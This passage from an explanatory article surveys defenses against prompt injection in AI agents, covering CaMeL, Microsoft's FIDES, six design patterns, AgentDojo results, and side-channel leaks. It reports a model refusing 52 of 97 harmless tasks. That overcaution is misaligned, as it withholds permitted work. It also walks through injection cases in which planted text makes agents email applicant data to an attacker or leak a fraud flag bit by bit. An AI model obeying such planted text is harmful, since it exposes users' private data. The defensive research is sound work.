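The interpreter also has to track the labels correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a tracking flaw that *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identified. Suppose a program sets "approved" to false, and changes it to true only if the ticket contains a certain phrase. When the phrase is missing, the second assignment never runs, so "approved" can keep its trusted label even though its value depended on the ticket. *The LLMbda Calculus* also provides a mathematical model of agents that researchers can use to prove how untrusted inputs may affect outputs. This is a stronger foundation than CaMeL's original code, but a company would still need an interpreter that matches the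 model.

### FIDES and information-flow control

CaMeL requires a complete program in advance. Microsoft's FIDES instead keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time, but limits what the agent can do after it reads something untrusted. Microsoft advises developers to assume that anything an agent can do for a user could also happen through a model's mistake or a prompt injection.

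FIDES uses information-flow control, an older security method that labels data and checks where it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each value two labels. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label can list the people allowed to read it. When the agent combines two values, the result gets the stricter label. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, the permitted readers of a summary of both are

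{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

A summary of a trusted document and an untrusted one is untrusted.

Two kinds of policy use these labels. For a consequential action, such as a payment, the decision to call the tool and all of its arguments must be trusted. For a message, FIDES requires that everyone who will receive it be allowed to read its contents. The message rule can't stop an attacker from influencing the agent, but it limits who can receive the data. Developers can relax the rule for actions, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient while letting the body of a message include text from the web.

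In an ordinary loop, these rules would block almost everything after the agent read its first outside email, because all its later decisions would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables, as in the dual-LLM pattern, but leaves trusted parts visible, such as the mail system's timestamp. The model can open a variable, but doing so makes the conversation untrusted, and the policies then block sensitive tools.

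The main model can also have a quarantined model answer a question in a restricted format. If a user asks the agent to check their email for a meeting request and create a calendar entry, the main model only needs a yes or no to continue. A yes or no carries one bit of information, and a choice from eight options carries at most three. A policy can allow actions based on a one-bit answer from an untrusted email but block those based on free text. An attacker could still create an unwanted calendar entry by causing a false yes, but couldn't use the answer to request a payment.

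Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that confidential data can't flow directly to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. The proof doesn't cover what an outsider might infer from the order or timing of the agent's tool calls or the size of a message. Like CaMeL, FIDES assumes that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trusted, and it depends on correct labels.

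### Six patterns for agents that do less

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on today's kind of language model. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs, and describe six ways to design them so that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input can't trigger any action with harmful side effects.

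| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Request a listed action, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any results | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
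| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about the attacker's own document wrong |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles outside text only through variables | Change the value of a variable |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change data that the program passes on |
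| Context minimization | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the step that runs before the removal |

CaMeL is the paper's example of the code-then-execute pattern. The simpler patterns may be enough for many companies. A customer service chatbot, for instance, might only retrieve a link to the customer's last order or direct them to the page for changing a password. This bot would be unable to resolve a complicated complaint, but text planted in an order couldn't influence it because the model never receives the order.

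The map-reduce pattern suits large collections of documents. In the paper's example, an agent searches a set of files for invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file, so an injection can at most cause the file containing it to be counted as an invoice. The attacker gains nothing from this, because uploading an actual invoice would have the same effect.

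### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 97 user tasks in a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel agency and bank. It pairs these tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address, to produce 629 test cases. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, then checks the state of the simulated accounts to determine whether the user or the attacker succeeded.

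In 2024, the best models completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. GPT-5.5 completed 89% in Peters-Gill and colleagues' 2026 tests, so models have become much better at the tasks themselves.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table compares FIDES with an ordinary agent, with and without policy checks. Completion rates are for runs without attacks. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the agent has to read a tool result before deciding what to do.

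| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks | Next step depends on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

In the tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without policy checks, and none succeeded against either agent with them. AgentDojo's code counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and concluded that none was a real breach.

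Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent with the same checks. But it completed 50% of tasks on average, while an agent with no checks completed 84%. The second comparison would matter more to a company that has no such protection.

Some of the loss comes from the model rather than the policies. GPT-4o often confused variable names, which probably explains much of the poor result on travel tasks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with the checks on. With the checks off, it completed only 6.3 percentage points fewer tasks than an ordinary o1 agent.

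The policies are essential to FIDES's security result. Without them, 21 attacks succeeded, because the model could open a variable and then follow instructions in the text inside. By comparison, 20 attacks succeeded against a simple defence that removes unneeded tools at the start of each task.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, each with its own CaMeL interpreter, and ran 949 attacks per model.

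| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any added defense, so this test can't show whether CaMeL would make it safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, since a large public competition found attacks that worked on every leading model it tested. CaMeL's low numbers are more informative than a filter's would be, because rewording an attack doesn't help it add a call to a fixed program.

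These agents ran without data policies, so the test measures the benefit of fixing the plan but not how many legitimate tasks a set of policies would block.

CaMeL made the agents less capable, but the drop was smaller with strong models. On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, it reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5's results on the AgentDojo tasks are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. The researchers suspect that the model associated the benchmark with attacks.

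Small models have much more trouble with CaMeL. *CapLite* (Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run on a single computer, and found that up to 68% of the programs they wrote for CaMeL failed to run. Nakayama's simpler design, also called CapLite, used about 17,100 tokens per task. That was 18% of CaMeL's total, so CaMeL must have used roughly 95,000.

### When one agent instructs another

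The few successful attacks on CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, a user asks an orchestrator (an agent that delegates work to other agents) to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetches the applicants' details, along with a planted instruction to email them to an outside address. The orchestrator puts the summary into a message for a notification agent. The notification agent treats that message as its user's request, so it writes a program that messages Julie and emails the attacker.

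Each agent followed its own plan correctly, but the untrusted text became a trusted instruction when it moved from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can request, this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more CaMeL agents if any of its tools returns untrusted results.

Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each handover two fields. One contains a plain instruction, such as "send the provided content to the recipient", and the interpreter rejects it if any part came from a tool. The other contains the data, with its labels, and the receiving agent's planner can't read it. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks it reduced completion by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

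A company that already uses CaMeL with several agents should add this. The proof covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one parent, so covering agents that exchange messages freely or share a memory would take further work.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Most of the tasks that failed in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests did so because the agent had to commit to a plan before it had any data, and then needed a step that the plan didn't contain. An ordinary agent would have called another tool. In some cases, the agent was asked for data on one period but received data on a nearby one, and the program continued as normal.

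Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as depending on data in this way. The proportion could be much higher at a support desk, where an agent often reads a ticket to find out what to do. Some of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES is designed to block most of these, because it can't distinguish a bill the user wants to pay from one that an attacker has altered.

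One reply is to plan for several possibilities in advance. The quarantined model could sort tickets into "refund", "copy of an invoice", "change of address" and "other", and the company could write a fixed procedure for each. Whoever wrote ticket 4821 might get it put in the wrong category, but couldn't add a procedure that emails a stranger's record. This seems like a good solution for routine tickets, but a person would still have to handle the rest, and if "other" covers half the tickets, the agent won't save much work.

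Better models should also help, since they can plan for more of the branches a task might need. They can't plan for everything, though, and a program with a branch for every possible request would give an attacker more branches to choose from.

### Writing policies and asking for approval

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and still finds Amazon's permission settings hard to understand, so he is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about policies.

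The burden may be smaller than it sounds, since Costa and colleagues needed only three general policies for all the tools in AgentDojo. CapLite goes further and derives its rules from the tools' argument formats. Before the agent reads any results, CapLite fixes every call that would change something, and it allows a call only if the user's request names who or what it would affect. Nakayama reports no successful attacks in 13,935 attempts. With the small models tested, agents under attack completed 29.0% of tasks with CapLite and 27.2% with CaMeL. However, a staff member would have to type the customer's email address into the request, because the agent couldn't take it from the ticket.

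Labelling the data may be harder than writing the rules. To get a clear baseline on AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a real company has no list of the fields that attackers will target. The guarantee fails without warning if the company labels too few fields as untrusted, and the agent can't do much if it labels too many. Costa and colleagues mention that a company could upgrade a document to "trusted" after an injection filter has checked it, but then the protection would be only as reliable as the filter.

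CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' 2026 extension of CaMeL, checks every path through an agent's program for policy violations before any tool runs. In one of their examples, an agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT would detect it before the investigation began and report it to the privileged model, which can repair the plan. The check can reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops.

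When a policy doesn't determine whether an action is allowed, CaMeL prompts the user to approve it. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as quickly as possible, and Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests he was right. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues hope that tracking where data comes from could make these requests more useful. "The address came from the body of ticket 4821 and isn't on file" gives a tired staff member a better chance of spotting a malicious action than "Allow send_email?" Nobody in these studies has tested whether people would refuse more often when given this information.

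### Leaks through the agent's choices

Labels on data can miss information that an agent reveals through its actions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses small, formally defined agents. In one example, a dual-LLM agent without labels sends a reply written by the quarantined model, and planted text makes that model copy private notes into the reply. CaMeL-style labels stop this leak, but they miss one in another example, where the agent's plan branches on the quarantined model's answer. An attacker can make that answer match one bit of the notes, then learn the bit from the branch the agent takes.

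A support desk could have the same problem. Suppose a quarantined model reads a ticket and the customer's internal file to decide whether a refund is due, and the agent then sends one of two standard replies. Text planted in the ticket could tell the model to answer yes if the fraud team has flagged the account. The ticket's sender would then learn about the flag from which reply arrives, even though neither reply contains anything confidential and both go to the right person.

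Leaking one bit per ticket is slow, but 20 tickets are enough to identify any six-digit number. CaMeL retries failed programs, which can leak information in a similar way, because whether a policy blocks a call may depend on private data. Peters-Gill and colleagues avoid this by not retrying.

Costa and colleagues chose not to block such leaks in FIDES. Blocking them would mean stopping the agent from using nearly any tool with publicly visible effects after it had read something confidential. Allowing them seems a reasonable compromise for most companies, since an attacker gains far less from a few yes-or-no answers than from a whole customer record. Developers can also avoid the leak in the refund example by having one model read the ticket and another read the internal file, so that no model receives both the planted text and the secret.

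### Are companies using these designs?

A sponsored column in SC Media in August 2026 said that no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI.

That was too broad if it meant this whole family of designs. Three months earlier, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) had announced the release of FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, FIDES comes with the toolkit's core package, labels every piece of content, and enforces policies before a sensitive tool runs. FIDES is a different system from CaMeL, but it borrows the quarantined model and the variables from the dual-LLM pattern.

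The column may still be right about the five products it named. They are finished agents, whereas Agent Framework is a toolkit. Its release doesn't show that many developers have built anything with FIDES. Microsoft says in its announcement that most agents in production rely on a defensive system prompt or a handmade list of permitted actions.
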